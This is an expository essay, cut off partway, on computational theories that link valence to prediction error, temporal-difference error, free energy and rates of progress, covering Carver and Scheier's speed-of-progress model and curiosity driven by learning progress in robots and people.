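# Valence as error dynamics and rate of progress: computational models and their application to AI

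## Valence and the quantities said to track it

Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of an affective state, meaning a feeling, mood or emotion. Relief has positive valence because it is pleasant, and dread has negative valence because it is unpleasant. Many philosophers and psychologists regard valence as the feature that distinguishes affective states from other mental states, such as seeing a chair or remembering a phone number.

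Several theories from psychology, neuroscience and machine learning tie valence to a quantity that one could in principle calculate. The quantity reflects how well things are going for a person, an animal or an artificial agent. In most versions it measures change: how fast a goal comes closer, how fast predictions improve, or how much better an outcome is than the agent expected. On such a view, a student who understands little of a subject but learns more each week may feel better about it than an expert who has stopped learning. Theorists disagree about which quantity matters, and they borrow terms from fields that sometimes use the same terms differently.

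### Feelings, reports and signals

Fear usually feels bad, and a warm bath usually feels good. *Affective experience in the predictive mind* (Fernandez Velasco and Loev, 2020) uses "valence" only for how good or bad an experience feels.

A self-report is what a person tells an experimenter, usually by moving a slider or picking a number. It is evidence about the felt state, often the best available, but people misremember, round off, and sometimes give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

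A functional signal is an internal state that affects behaviour and learning as we would expect a feeling to. It makes the system approach or avoid something, carry on or stop, or learn faster or slower, and it can do so whether or not the system feels anything. Fernandez Velasco and Loev note that some researchers now use the term "unconscious valence" for signals that steer behaviour in this way without being felt. They also show how much motivation and pleasure can differ, using the example of a heavy smoker who regularly has cigarettes that taste unpleasant and still badly wants the next one. It would be wrong to infer the smoker's enjoyment from the strength of the craving.

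Some experiments measure affect without asking people how they feel. In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, describes a study by Dreisbach and Fischer in which a conflicting word made people quicker to judge negative words or pictures than positive ones. This suggests that the conflict was mildly unpleasant. In a later study by Schouppe and colleagues, solving the conflict left people in a more positive state than an easy item did. Van de Cruys takes this as suggestive support for the idea that resolving an error feels good. But a reaction time can shift without the person noticing any feeling, so the result is primarily evidence about a functional signal, and applying it to experience requires a further inference.

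For machines, we also need to distinguish represented signals from merely computed ones. A represented signal is a quantity that the system encodes in its internal state and uses, as a thermostat uses its temperature reading. A merely computed signal is a quantity that an observer or a training program calculates about the system, such as the yearly average temperature an engineer works out from the thermostat's log. The thermostat itself neither contains nor uses that average. If valence depends on some quantity, it matters a good deal whether the system contains that quantity or an outsider could work it out.

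### Prediction error, with and without reward

A prediction error is the difference between what a system predicted and what it received. Someone who lifts a nearly empty milk carton, believing it is full, jerks it into the air. The error is the difference between the weight she expected and the weight she felt. Predictive processing is an influential theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to correct itself. An error of this kind has a size, but it doesn't indicate whether the outcome is good or bad.

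A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so it can be positive or negative. If a waiter expects a tip of £10 and gets £15, the error is +5; if he gets £5, it is −5. If he gets exactly £10, the error is zero, even if he welcomes the money.

Rewards often come long after the events that lead to them, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error, has a version of the idea that copes with delay. The agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward it can expect from each situation, which researchers call the value V of that state. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is then

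δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the present state, V(next) is the value of the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take a job applicant whose present prospects are worth 40 on some scale. A letter invites her to an interview, which puts her in a state worth 60. With γ at 0.95 and no money yet in hand, δ = 0 + 0.95 × 60 − 40 = +17. Had she known for certain that the letter was coming, her earlier state would already have been worth 57 and δ would have been zero. So a TD error can be large when no reward has arrived, provided that prospects have changed in a way the agent did not foresee. The agent then uses δ to correct its estimate of V, upwards after a positive error and downwards after a negative one.

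### Generative models, free energy and active inference

The remaining terms come from the predictive-processing literature. A generative model is a system's internal model of what causes its sensations. Suppose a crash from the kitchen wakes someone at night. Her generative model includes a cat, which often knocks things over, and burglars, who rarely break in, along with how likely each is to make such a noise. She can use this model to predict sounds from causes and to infer the probable cause of a sound.

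The model also fixes how surprising the crash is. "Surprise" here is a technical term for the improbability of a sensation under the model, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, and it need not involve feeling startled. A system in a complicated world usually cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, which Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, write as

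free energy = divergence + surprise

The divergence measures how far the system's current beliefs about the causes are from those that its model and the evidence justify. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise, which is what "upper bound on surprise" means.

Suppose the sleeper's model gives a crash on any one night a probability of 1 in 100, so the surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Suppose also that, under the model, a crash has a 90% chance of being the cat and a 10% chance of being a burglar. Half awake, she puts the odds at 50:50. The divergence between her odds and the model's is about 0.5, so her free energy is about 5.1. When she wakes fully and settles on 90:10, the divergence drops to zero and her free energy falls to 4.6, which is as low as further thought about this crash can bring it under this model.

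Under simplifying assumptions (roughly, that the relevant probabilities follow bell curves), lowering free energy is equivalent to lowering prediction error, with each error weighted by its precision. Precision is the confidence that the system assigns to a signal or belief, formally defined as the inverse of the variance. Fernandez Velasco and Loev give the example of a poorly lit room, where a shape that doesn't match one's expectations counts for less than it would in good light because the mismatch may well be noise.

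Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to minimise free energy. An agent can do this by revising its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit them. In this theory, an agent's preferences are observations it expects. Deterding, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper on why people enjoy video games, give the example of someone who is cold and has low blood sugar. The body has a fixed expectation of being warm and fed, its present state violates that expectation, and the person removes the error by making a hot chocolate.

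This treatment of wanting as a kind of expecting is contentious. The neuroscientists Gershman and Daw asked whether a person who has been poor all her life should turn down a winning lottery ticket, since wealth is a very improbable state for her. Van de Cruys replies that she holds many predictions at once. She still expects to eat and to provide for her family, and the ticket helps fulfil those expectations even though it upsets others. He concedes that the difference between likely and desired states needs more work. The dispute matters for valence because if an agent's expectations include its needs, falling error means that its life is getting better in at least some respect. Otherwise, falling error may mean only that the agent understands its situation better, even if that situation is terrible.

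### Level, rate and relative rate

This literature uses names like "error" and "progress" for three different quantities, which can imply opposite valences at the same moment. Suppose a cyclist starts riding home from 100 km away. She checks the remaining distance every hour and expects to cover 15 km each hour.

| Hours ridden | Distance left (level) | Covered in the last hour (rate) | Rate minus the expected 15 (relative rate) |
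|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | +5 |
| 3 | 65 | 5 | −10 |

The level is the distance left, which control theorists would call the discrepancy between the present state and the goal state. She is still far from home at every check, so a theory that tied valence to level would predict that she feels bad all day, though slightly less so each hour. The rate is the speed at which the gap closes. It is positive throughout, so a rate theory predicts that she feels good all day, most of all in the second hour. The relative rate is that speed minus the expected rate, which is the speed she takes as her standard. It is −5 in the first hour, +5 in the second and −10 in the third. A relative-rate theory therefore predicts that she feels bad in the first hour, good in the second and worst in the third, even though she ends the third hour closer to home than at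 any earlier time.

The level view is the simplest. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* attributes a form of it to Chetverikov and Kristjánsson, who propose that fulfilled perceptual predictions bring positive affect and prediction errors bring negative affect. Van de Cruys also treated prediction errors as negative in themselves in earlier work with Johan Wagemans. Fernandez Velasco and Loev point out that a working brain always has some prediction error, so valence would always be negative and good moments would only be less bad ones. One could add a threshold below which error counts as acceptable, but the threshold would need its own explanation, and the theory would lose the simplicity that made it appealing.

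For a related reason, Van de Cruys moved to the rate at which error changes. A large error may go with pleasure as long as it is shrinking. Food is worth more to someone very hungry than to someone who has just had lunch, and he attributes this to the larger drop in error that eating brings. Joffily and Coricelli had already defined valence as the rate of change of free energy with the sign reversed, so falling free energy gives positive valence. Critics can object that this definition makes valence neutral whenever free energy is constant, whether its level is low or very high.

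The plain rate of error reduction does not fit some ordinary experiences. A person walking down the street continuously reduces sensorimotor errors but, as Van de Cruys observes, generally feels very little about it. Following the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, he suggests that people come to expect a certain rate and feel marked emotion when the actual rate departs from it. *Losing Ourselves*, a paper on meditation and depersonalisation, likewise describes an agent that expects a course of action to reduce error at a certain rate and judges its performance against that expectation. On this account, someone with a very high standard can make excellent progress and still feel mostly bad. Standards also adjust to experience, so steady progress should come to feel less good, an effect Deterding and colleagues compare to a treadmill.

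Relative rate is easy to confuse with acceleration, but it compares a speed with a standard, while acceleration compares it with an earlier speed. A cyclist who rides 10 km in one hour and 12 km in the next has accelerated, but she is still 3 km short if she expected to ride 15 km in the second hour. The two measures agree only when the standard is the previous hour's speed. Carver and Scheier compared the level, the rate and changes in the rate to distance, speed and acceleration, and Deterding and colleagues describe doing better than expected as an acceleration of error reduction. The phrase "expected rate" can also mislead. Fernandez Velasco and Loev propose that valence corresponds to the expected rate of error reduction, by which they mean a forecast of progress and not a standard that actual progress has to meet.

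The TD error corresponds to the relative rate, although its formula has no term for speed. Suppose the cyclist receives a reward of −1 for each hour on the road, and the value V of her position is minus the number of hours she still expects to need, which is the distance left divided by 15. With no discounting (γ = 1), the error in the first hour is δ = −1 − 90/15 + 100/15, or about −0.33. The errors in the next two hours are +0.33 and −0.67. Multiplied by 15, the three errors are −5, +5 and −10, which match the last column of the table. V already accounts for the progress she expects to make, so δ measures only the departure from it.

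Carver and Scheier's model of goal pursuit uses the relative rate. Research on curiosity in robots and people mostly uses the plain rate, measured as the fall in prediction error with practice, and Joffily and Coricelli's agent uses the rate at which free energy falls. In a simulated rat designed by Casper Hesp and colleagues, valence is a change in the rat's confidence in its own plans. This is closest to the relative rate, because confidence changes when the plans go better or worse than the rat expected. Studies of happiness during gambling use reward prediction errors, which compare an amount with an expected amount but don't measure speed. Explanations of pleasure in music, insight and easy perception appeal to falling error, often to error that falls unexpectedly fast. Steady pain and quiet contentment are hard to explain with any theory based on change, because the feeling lasts while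 little seems to improve or worsen, which is a reason to consider the level as well. Work on joy and distress in artificial agents computes both from TD errors. For language models, the obvious candidates are errors that a training program calculates, but showing that the model represents any of them requires separate evidence.

Each proposal can be tested empirically by whether its quantity tracks reported feeling, across people and situations, better than its rivals do. For example, *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* fitted a model to people's valence during a series of gambles and estimated a weight of 0.49 for prediction error and 0.26 for the gamble's expected value, so better-than-expected outcomes and higher expected values both went with more pleasant states. A separate question is whether having the quantity would amount to feeling anything. Van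 de Cruys holds that valence is nothing over and above the dynamics of error, but a spreadsheet could compute the same weighted sum, and few people would think that it felt pleasure.

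## Carver and Scheier's speed-of-progress model of affect

Carver and Scheier thought that good and bad feelings depend more on how fast people approach a goal than on whether they reach it. In their model, people feel good when they approach a goal faster than a certain standard and bad when they approach it more slowly. They published the model in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect* (1990) and expanded it in *Control Processes and Affect* (1998), a chapter of their book on self-regulation.

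### Two feedback loops

A thermostat is a simple feedback loop. It senses the temperature of a room, compares the reading with its setting, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The heating then changes the temperature that the thermostat senses. Carver and Scheier think that much human action works this way. For example, a translator working on a 300-page book notices how much she has done, compares it with a finished translation, and works to reduce the discrepancy. We can call this the action loop.

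The affect loop runs alongside the action loop and monitors how well it is doing. Its input is the rate at which the discrepancy shrinks. Its reference value is also a rate, the one that the person treats as good enough. If D is the discrepancy, v = −dD/dt is the speed at which it shrinks, and v* is the reference rate, then the error in the affect loop is

e = v − v*

According to Carver and Scheier, we experience this error as affect. It feels good when e is positive and bad when e is negative, and we feel little when the two rates are too close to tell apart. If the translator's reference rate is 10 pages a day, she feels bad on a day when she translates 6 (e = −4) and good on a day when she translates 13 (e = +3). The formula doesn't include the number of pages left.

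The affect loop also produces a rough sense of how likely she is to succeed. At Monday's pace the book would take her 50 days instead of 30, and she may start to doubt that she can deliver it. In this model, negative affect normally leads to more effort, but enough doubt leads a person to scale back the goal or abandon it.

In a later chapter written with two clinical scientists, Carver and Scheier explain the need for two loops by pointing to control engineering, where designers often pair loops like this. A device with both can respond quickly without overshooting its target and swinging back and forth. They suggest that people would benefit from the same combination. This is a reason to expect such a system in people, but not evidence that one exists.

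The model also covers things that people want to get away from. A hiker on a ridge wants to increase her distance from a thunderstorm. If she gets away faster than she needs to, she feels relief, and if she is too slow, she feels anxious. The comparison of speeds is the same, but the feelings differ from those of someone pursuing a prize. Carver and Scheier sort them as follows:

| | Faster than the standard | Slower than the standard |
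|---|---|---|
| Approaching something wanted | eagerness, excitement, elation | frustration, anger, sadness |
| Getting away from a threat | relief, contentment | fear, guilt, anxiety |

Contentment fits awkwardly here, since a contented person need not be escaping from anything.

Carver and Scheier give acceleration a separate role, linking sudden changes of speed to surprise. This may help explain why an overnight improvement feels different from one that takes a month.

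The reference rate also adapts to experience, which Carver and Scheier describe as a normal recalibration of the affect system. As a simple illustration, suppose the reference rate moves one fifth of the way towards the latest speed each day. If the translator starts with a reference rate of 10 pages a day and translates 15 every day, her error is +5 on the first day, then +4, +3.2 and about +2.6 on the next three. Her pleasure fades although her speed hasn't changed. The reference rate has to change more slowly than the affect, because if it caught up at once there would be no error to produce affect.

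### Does speed affect feeling?

It was already established that satisfaction with an outcome depends on its level and on how far that level is from a reference level. Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, proposed that satisfaction also depends on velocity, the first derivative of the outcome over time. When choosing between imaginary situations, people preferred improving outcomes to constant ones and constant outcomes to worsening ones. They even preferred a salary that started at $75,000 and rose by 5% a year to a constant $100,000, although the rising salary would need six raises to overtake the constant one and would by then have paid about $90,000 less in total.

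This preference was about imagined careers, and people may choose the rising salary because they take raises as a sign of respect or expect the rise to continue for decades. It is also unclear whether they were imagining progress towards a fixed target or one that rose every year. In a later questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, Hsee, Abelson and Peter Salovey found that velocity counted for more when the question described the outcome in terms of change, when the outcome was something to enjoy rather than a means to something else, and when the person controlled it. The effect of wording is a problem for the view that speed alone determines how people feel, since rewording a question doesn't change the speed.

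In *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect*, Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) had participants perform a task ambiguous enough that the experimenters could control the feedback. The feedback showed some participants improving and others declining, but everyone ended at the same level of performance. The better the trend participants perceived, the more their mood improved.

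The final level can't explain this result, because everyone ended at the same level. Average performance can't explain it either, because people who climbed to that level had done worse on average than people who fell to it. The result is good evidence against a theory based only on level, but much weaker evidence for a reference rate. We would expect the same result if affect depended only on speed, with no standard for comparison. The ordinary tendency to judge a score by contrast with earlier ones would also produce it.

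Chang, Johnson and Lord (2010) tried to measure the standard by asking employees how fast their working conditions were changing and how fast they would ideally change. Employees were more satisfied with their jobs when the gap between the two speeds was smaller. This fits the model if, as seems likely, most employees' conditions were changing more slowly than their ideal. But the model also predicts that people who exceed their standard are happier than people who just meet it.

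Across two studies, Chang, Johnson and Lord found that speed predicted people's reactions even after accounting for the remaining discrepancy. The two also interacted, so that a large discrepancy reduced satisfaction less when progress was fast. The formula doesn't include the discrepancy, D, but it can accommodate these results if D affects the reference rate. With 10 days left, the translator needs to do 10 pages a day if 100 pages remain and 20 if 200 remain. Someone further behind may therefore feel worse at the same speed because her standard is higher. This explanation makes Carver and Scheier's theory harder to distinguish from one in which people care about both discrepancy and speed.

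Beck, Scholer and Hughes (2017), in *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences*, separated distance from speed by interfering with people's progress. In two experiments, with 62 and 134 participants, people did simulated office work to earn $5. Partway through, some were set back and others were slowed down. Suppose someone has an hour to fill 60 envelopes and fills one a minute. After half an hour, an experimenter could destroy 10 of her finished envelopes or slow her to two every three minutes. Either way, she would end the hour with 50. Beck and colleagues similarly matched their disturbances so that both had the same effect on the chance of winning the money.

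Both kinds of disturbance reduced enthusiasm and increased frustration, but the effects of the slower rate lasted longer. The model explains this well. Losing 10 envelopes sets a person back briefly before she returns to her usual speed, whereas the awkward work keeps her below her standard until the end. The result also counts against the idea that people were only reacting to a lower chance of the prize, since that chance fell equally in both groups. But participants may not have known this, and someone who keeps working at a slower rate might reasonably suspect that her chances are worse than those of someone who had one accident.

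In all these cases people could still fail. Phan and Beck (2020), in *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, asked whether speed matters when success is practically certain. In two experiments, with 147 and 179 participants, people did two simulated work tasks in sequence. Those who progressed quickly on the first task expected to have more time for the second. In one experiment, this expectation predicted greater happiness only if they thought the second task would be enjoyable. In the other, it did so only if they thought the second task would pay well.

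The finding limits the model considerably. If affect depends only on e, beating the standard should feel good whatever comes next, but Phan and Beck's participants seem to have cared about what their speed would get them. A temporal-difference error fits this result better, because finishing early raises the value of one's situation only if the extra time is worth something. Carver and Scheier could answer that people have larger goals, such as an enjoyable afternoon or a good day's pay, and that speed on a small task matters when it speeds up progress on a larger one. That seems plausible, but then the model can predict how a person will feel only if we know which goal she has in mind.

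Outside the laboratory, the evidence for a link between progress and feeling is broader but harder to interpret. The psychologist Joachim Brunstein found that undergraduates who perceived more progress towards their life goals later reported greater well-being. Other researchers tracked students' goals and grades every three weeks over a 15-week semester, which let them calculate speed without relying on the students' impressions. *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) describes two studies, each lasting two weeks, in which people answered questions during their daily lives. The researchers proposed that people feel better when they behave in an extraverted way because they sense faster progress, and worse in neurotic states because they sense slower progress. The data supported each pairwise link in this account. But when the same person rates both her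 mood and her progress, a good mood may make her progress look faster. Calculated speeds avoid that problem, but they don't account for the speed each student would have considered adequate.

### Does happiness make people ease off?

The evidence so far concerns only half of a feedback loop, how speed influences affect. Affect could track speed without influencing it, as a car's speedometer does. For there to be a loop, affect must also change how hard people work, and thereby their speed.

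Carver and Scheier compare the affect system to cruise control. When a car drops below the set speed, the device supplies more fuel, and when the car exceeds it, the device cuts the fuel and lets the car coast. Likewise, negative affect should make people push harder and positive affect should make them ease off. Many people find the second prediction odd, since we usually expect someone who enjoys how a project is going to work harder on it.

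Carver's explanation is that people nearly always have several goals. In *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (2010), Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, including Carver, trace part of the idea to Herbert Simon, who regarded negative emotion as a demand to give a neglected goal higher priority. Positive affect would indicate that a goal can wait. When the translator is three pages ahead on Tuesday, she can stop early and do her tax return. A common objection is that people don't deliberately slack off because they are happy. Fulford and colleagues reply that they claim only a tendency to shift effort. It need not be intentional, people can override it, and it may well be bad for the goal they turn away from.

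To test this, Fulford and colleagues asked 24 people, half with bipolar disorder in remission and half with no history of mood disorder, to choose three goals each and answer questions about them three times a day for 21 days. Each time, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much effort they had made towards each goal, how much closer they had come, and how much closer they expected to get by the next time. The researchers subtracted the expected progress from the progress participants later reported, then examined how effort changed in the following period.

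When people exceeded their expectations by one point, their effort fell by about 0.34 points. When they fell short by one point, it rose by about 0.25. This coasting after unexpected progress was stronger in people without bipolar disorder, whose effort fell by 0.50 points for each point, compared with 0.19 in people with the disorder. Fulford and colleagues suggest that weaker coasting could help explain how a success can develop into mania, because the person continues at full effort when others would relax. The response to slow progress was less clear, as the increase in effort among people without bipolar disorder alone fell just short of statistical significance.

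Some of this has a simpler explanation. Someone who works unusually hard one morning will probably make more progress than she expected, and will probably work less hard that afternoon simply because few people work unusually hard twice in a row. The researchers used the morning's progress to measure the surprise and the morning's effort as the baseline for the change in effort, so an unusually productive morning affects both measures. The controls they describe, for time of day and people's expectations, don't remove this problem. Daily quotas are another problem. One sample goal was to spend two hours each day on a work project, and someone who has done her two hours by lunch has a good reason to stop, whatever her mood.

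Fulford and colleagues didn't measure affect. Their results fit a loop in which surprising progress produces pleasure and pleasure reduces effort, but they fit equally well if surprising progress reduces effort directly and pleasure has no effect on it.

Experiments can help with the problem of unusually hard-working mornings, because an experimenter can control what people learn about their progress. *On the mechanics of goal striving* describes two experiments in which participants decided whether strings of letters were words. They could earn a bonus by giving a certain number of correct answers and a certain number of fast ones, so they had both an accuracy goal and a speed goal. The experiments showed that participants coasted on one goal and shifted their focus towards the other. According to the paper, evidence for either effect had been scarce, although both are central to the model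 that Carver and Scheier published in 1990.

The best evidence on the role of the feeling itself comes from three studies by Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, which Fulford and colleagues summarise. When people were relatively close to a goal, positive feelings led them to reduce their effort towards it and move to another. The condition that people were close to the goal matters because the original formula does not include distance.

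In Beck and colleagues' second experiment, more enthusiastic participants put in more effort and performed better, while more frustrated ones performed worse. A simple reading of the cruise-control model predicts something closer to the opposite, with frustration making people try harder and enthusiasm making them coast.

Carver and Scheier could reply in two ways. First, these participants had just suffered a setback and may still have been far from the prize, so they had no spare progress that would let them coast. Second, the model predicts that people push harder only until they fall so far behind that they doubt they can succeed, and then they give up. Frustration can therefore go with either more effort or less, depending on how much doubt comes with it.

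Both replies are reasonable, and the second has been part of the theory from early on. But they make the loop hard to refute, because it fits whether frustrated people work harder or give up. To test the model, researchers would have to measure confidence separately and predict in advance at what point people switch from working harder to giving up.

### What is the standard, and can anyone measure it?

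The reference rate raises a similar difficulty. If a student makes rapid progress and feels miserable, a defender of the model can say that her reference rate was even higher. If another student gets almost nothing done and feels fine, the defender can say that his was very low. These explanations are circular if the reference rate is inferred from the feeling it is supposed to explain.

Carver's work with Fulford and colleagues shows one way to measure the standard for progress independently of affect. Participants stated how much progress they expected before they made it, so the researchers could tell who had exceeded expectations without asking how anyone felt. However, the study did not measure affect itself. Chang, Johnson and Lord measured satisfaction along with the standard, which was the employee's ideal speed, but an employee who is unhappy for other reasons may well decide that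 things should move faster.

They also measured different standards. Fulford and colleagues asked what people expected, while Chang, Johnson and Lord asked what would be ideal. Carver and Scheier themselves variously describe the standard as an acceptable, desired, intended, needed or expected rate. These rates can easily differ. Suppose the translator has flu. She needs 10 pages a day to meet her deadline, expects to manage only 6, and translates 8. Measured against her expectation, e = +2 and she should feel good, but measured against her need, e = −2 and she should feel bad. Perhaps she feels good when she thinks about her illness and bad when she thinks about her deadline. But unless the theory specifies which standard applies when, it doesn't predict even whether her affect is positive or negative.

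For the same reason, it matters how quickly standards adapt. In Fulford and colleagues' study, people with bipolar disorder expected more progress than the others (an average of 1.65, compared with 1.14), but both groups exceeded their expectations by the same average amount. A natural explanation is that people learn how fast they usually progress and expect roughly that. Such an expectation would adapt fairly easily, but a deadline is fixed, so a person who is too slow to meet it could feel bad for months. The lasting frustration that Beck and colleagues found could come from a standard set by the deadline, or from an expectation that adapts too slowly to catch up within one experimental session.

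In Carver and Scheier's model, people can also judge their speed of progress over different periods. A translator who throws out a bad chapter has gone backwards that day but may still have made excellent progress over the month. This is realistic, since people do cheer themselves up by taking the longer view. But the period is another quantity that researchers have to measure before the model can make a definite prediction.

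Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura raise a more basic objection, that goals enter the model as a "deus ex machina" that needs no explanation. The same objection applies to the reference rate. An engineer can choose a machine's set speed, but something in a person's history or circumstances has to explain why 10 pages a day feels adequate to her and shameful to a colleague. I don't think this refutes the model, because a theory can explain how a reference rate affects feelings without explaining where the rate comes from.

 

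Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods. Each morning, they could ask translators how many pages they need to finish, how many they expect to finish and how many they hope to finish. They could then count the pages and ask the translators about their mood and confidence at midday, and measure their effort in the afternoon. On days when the three standards differ, each would predict a different mood. If mood did not predict the afternoon's effort once the researchers controlled for the page count, affect would look more like a readout of progress than part of the mechanism that regulates effort.

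## Learning progress in curious machines and curious people

Unlike Carver and Scheier's translator, who has a book to finish, the learners in curiosity research have no assigned goal, and researchers ask what they should do next. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s that they should do whatever improves their model of the world fastest. He thinks people also find things interesting because of how fast they are learning from them, and that much of our pleasure in art, science and jokes comes from noticing a pattern we had missed.

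On this view the plain rate of improvement is a reward in itself, even when it is lower than the learner expected.

### Bits saved by a better model

Schmidhuber's first curious system, from 1990, had a controller that chose its actions and a predictor, a neural network that forecast what the system would sense next. The controller's reward was proportional to the predictor's error, on the assumption that a network learns most where it is most wrong. That assumption fails when the error comes from randomness, because an agent can watch noise forever without learning to predict it. In 1991 he therefore rewarded the controller for expected improvements in the predictor. Another network learned how much the predictor would change in different situations, so it could learn that noise caused large errors but changed the predictor little in the long run.

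Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that gives an event a probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions allow shorter descriptions. Suppose someone hears 100 notes that alternate between high and low. At first she hears no pattern and gives each note a probability of 1/2, which costs 1 bit per note. Once she catches the alternation, she gives each coming note a probability of 0.9, which costs about 0.15 bits. Her reward is

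reward = bits the old model needs − bits the new model needs = 100 − 15 = 85

where both models encode the same 100 notes. Schmidhuber also counts the bits it takes to state the rule, so the true figure would be a little lower. If she hears the melody again and her model doesn't improve, the reward is 15 − 15 = 0. If the notes are random, it is 100 − 100 = 0.

Schmidhuber treats interest as the rate at which beauty increases. An observer finds something beautiful when she can describe it in few bits, given what she already knows, and interesting while the number of bits is still falling. Her reward comes from this decrease. A pretty face can therefore become boring without becoming less pretty.

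Compression progress compares how well an earlier and a later model encode the same data, whereas the rate of change of free energy, which Joffily and Coricelli use to define valence, compares one moment of experience with the next. Suppose a reader gives up on a legal contract that takes her 8 bits a word to encode and picks up a comic that takes 2. Her surprise drops by 6 bits a word, and her free energy drops with it, although she has learned nothing. Her compression progress is zero, because her model would still need 8 bits a word to encode the contract. A student can also make compression progress while her free energy rises, if reading each chapter of a textbook helps her understand the next but the chapters get harder so quickly that her errors keep growing.

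It isn't obvious whether falling free energy or compression progress better matches what people feel. Putting down the contract may well be a relief, which only falling free energy predicts. But the student may enjoy her textbook, which only compression progress predicts.

Schmidhuber's evidence that progress feels good is mostly anecdotal. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he kept them up for one second, then two, then four, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. His daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up. He attributes the grins to a stream of sensations with new regularities to learn. But he also wanted to juggle, and Carver and Scheier could explain his grin by fast progress towards that goal.

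Schmidhuber allows for other sources of pleasure. A hot bath on a cold day brings what he calls external reward, and an agent's total reward could be the sum of external and intrinsic reward. This helps explain why some discoveries are unwelcome. A patient who realises that five puzzling symptoms all come from one fatal disease has compressed her data considerably, but she feels terrible. Schmidhuber could reply that a large external loss outweighs her small intrinsic gain. Compression progress is then at most one ingredient of valence, and it explains little about negative valence. When progress stops, the intrinsic reward falls to zero, which fits boredom but not grief or fear.

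### A robot that compares like with like

A practical learner can't re-encode its whole history every time its model changes. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) gave a robot an estimate of progress that took less computation, based on its recent errors. They also wanted to avoid a flaw in some earlier designs, which compared a robot's latest errors with those from shortly before, whatever it had been doing. They point out that such a robot could get more reward by switching from a hard activity to an easy one than by getting better at either.

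Their robot sorts its experiences into regions. It stores each experience as a list of numbers for what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. It starts with one region, and when a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the robot splits it in two at the cut that makes the outcomes within each half most alike. For example, if a toy reacts differently to high and low sounds, a cut by pitch will group similar reactions together. Each region has its own predictor and list of squared errors.

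To estimate progress in a region, the robot averages roughly the last 25 errors there and compares the result with the same average 15 experiences earlier:

learning progress = earlier mean error − recent mean error

Only experiences in that region count, so the robot can leave an activity for an hour and resume the record where it stopped. Before acting, it lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random, which gives it a chance to detect that a neglected activity has become learnable.

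Suppose the robot has three activities to choose from:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the learnable activity shows progress, so the robot picks it. A robot that sought high error would now pick the random activity, and one that sought low error would stay with the activity it has mastered. Seeking medium error wouldn't help much, because the random and learnable activities have similar errors. Once the error on the learnable activity has also dropped to 0.05 and stays there, the robot has no reason to prefer any of the three.

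Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that made sounds near a toy. Sounds in one range made the toy move at random, and those in another made it jump to the robot. Sounds in a third made it stop, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot knew none of this in advance. It tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and later moved on to the stationary toy, which was harder. A robot that always acted at random was ahead early on, but across 100 runs the curious robot learned the harder case about 2.6 times as fast.

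The second test used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or bash. The robot tried to predict whether it would see a toy, have something in its mouth, or detect something swinging in front of it. In one run it first concentrated on looking around, then bit and bashed in no particular direction, and only later aimed its bites and blows at the right toys, although nobody had given it these goals. Each run took most of a day, so the researchers built a simulation from the robot's recorded experiences and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78% of them. It followed the full sequence, from looking around to clumsy attempts to well-aimed ones, in only 34%.

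Learning progress can evidently produce behaviour that resembles curiosity. It is also a represented signal in the robot, because the robot calculates it from its own records and uses it to decide what to do. We can't tell from the robot's choices whether progress is pleasant, but we can at least ask people whether it is for them.

### What people choose and what infants watch

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) offered people a similar set of activities in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. In an online game, 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and immediately found out whether they were right. The monsters belonged to four families. In the easiest family, only one feature varied, and it determined the food. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features.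 In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants played 250 rounds in which they were free to choose the family. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

Participants who expected a test spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, more than on any other. Those without a goal favoured the easiest family, spending 33% of their rounds on it. Neither group as a whole behaved like a learner who simply follows progress.

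The evidence for learning progress comes from a model of each person's choices, which gave every family a utility:

utility = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × recent change in accuracy

Ten and colleagues measured accuracy over the last 15 guesses about that family, and measured change as the difference in accuracy between the early and late parts of those guesses. They estimated the weights on these two terms that best predicted each participant's choices. Even after a penalty for the extra term, the model with both terms did better than the models with only one for more than 70% of participants.

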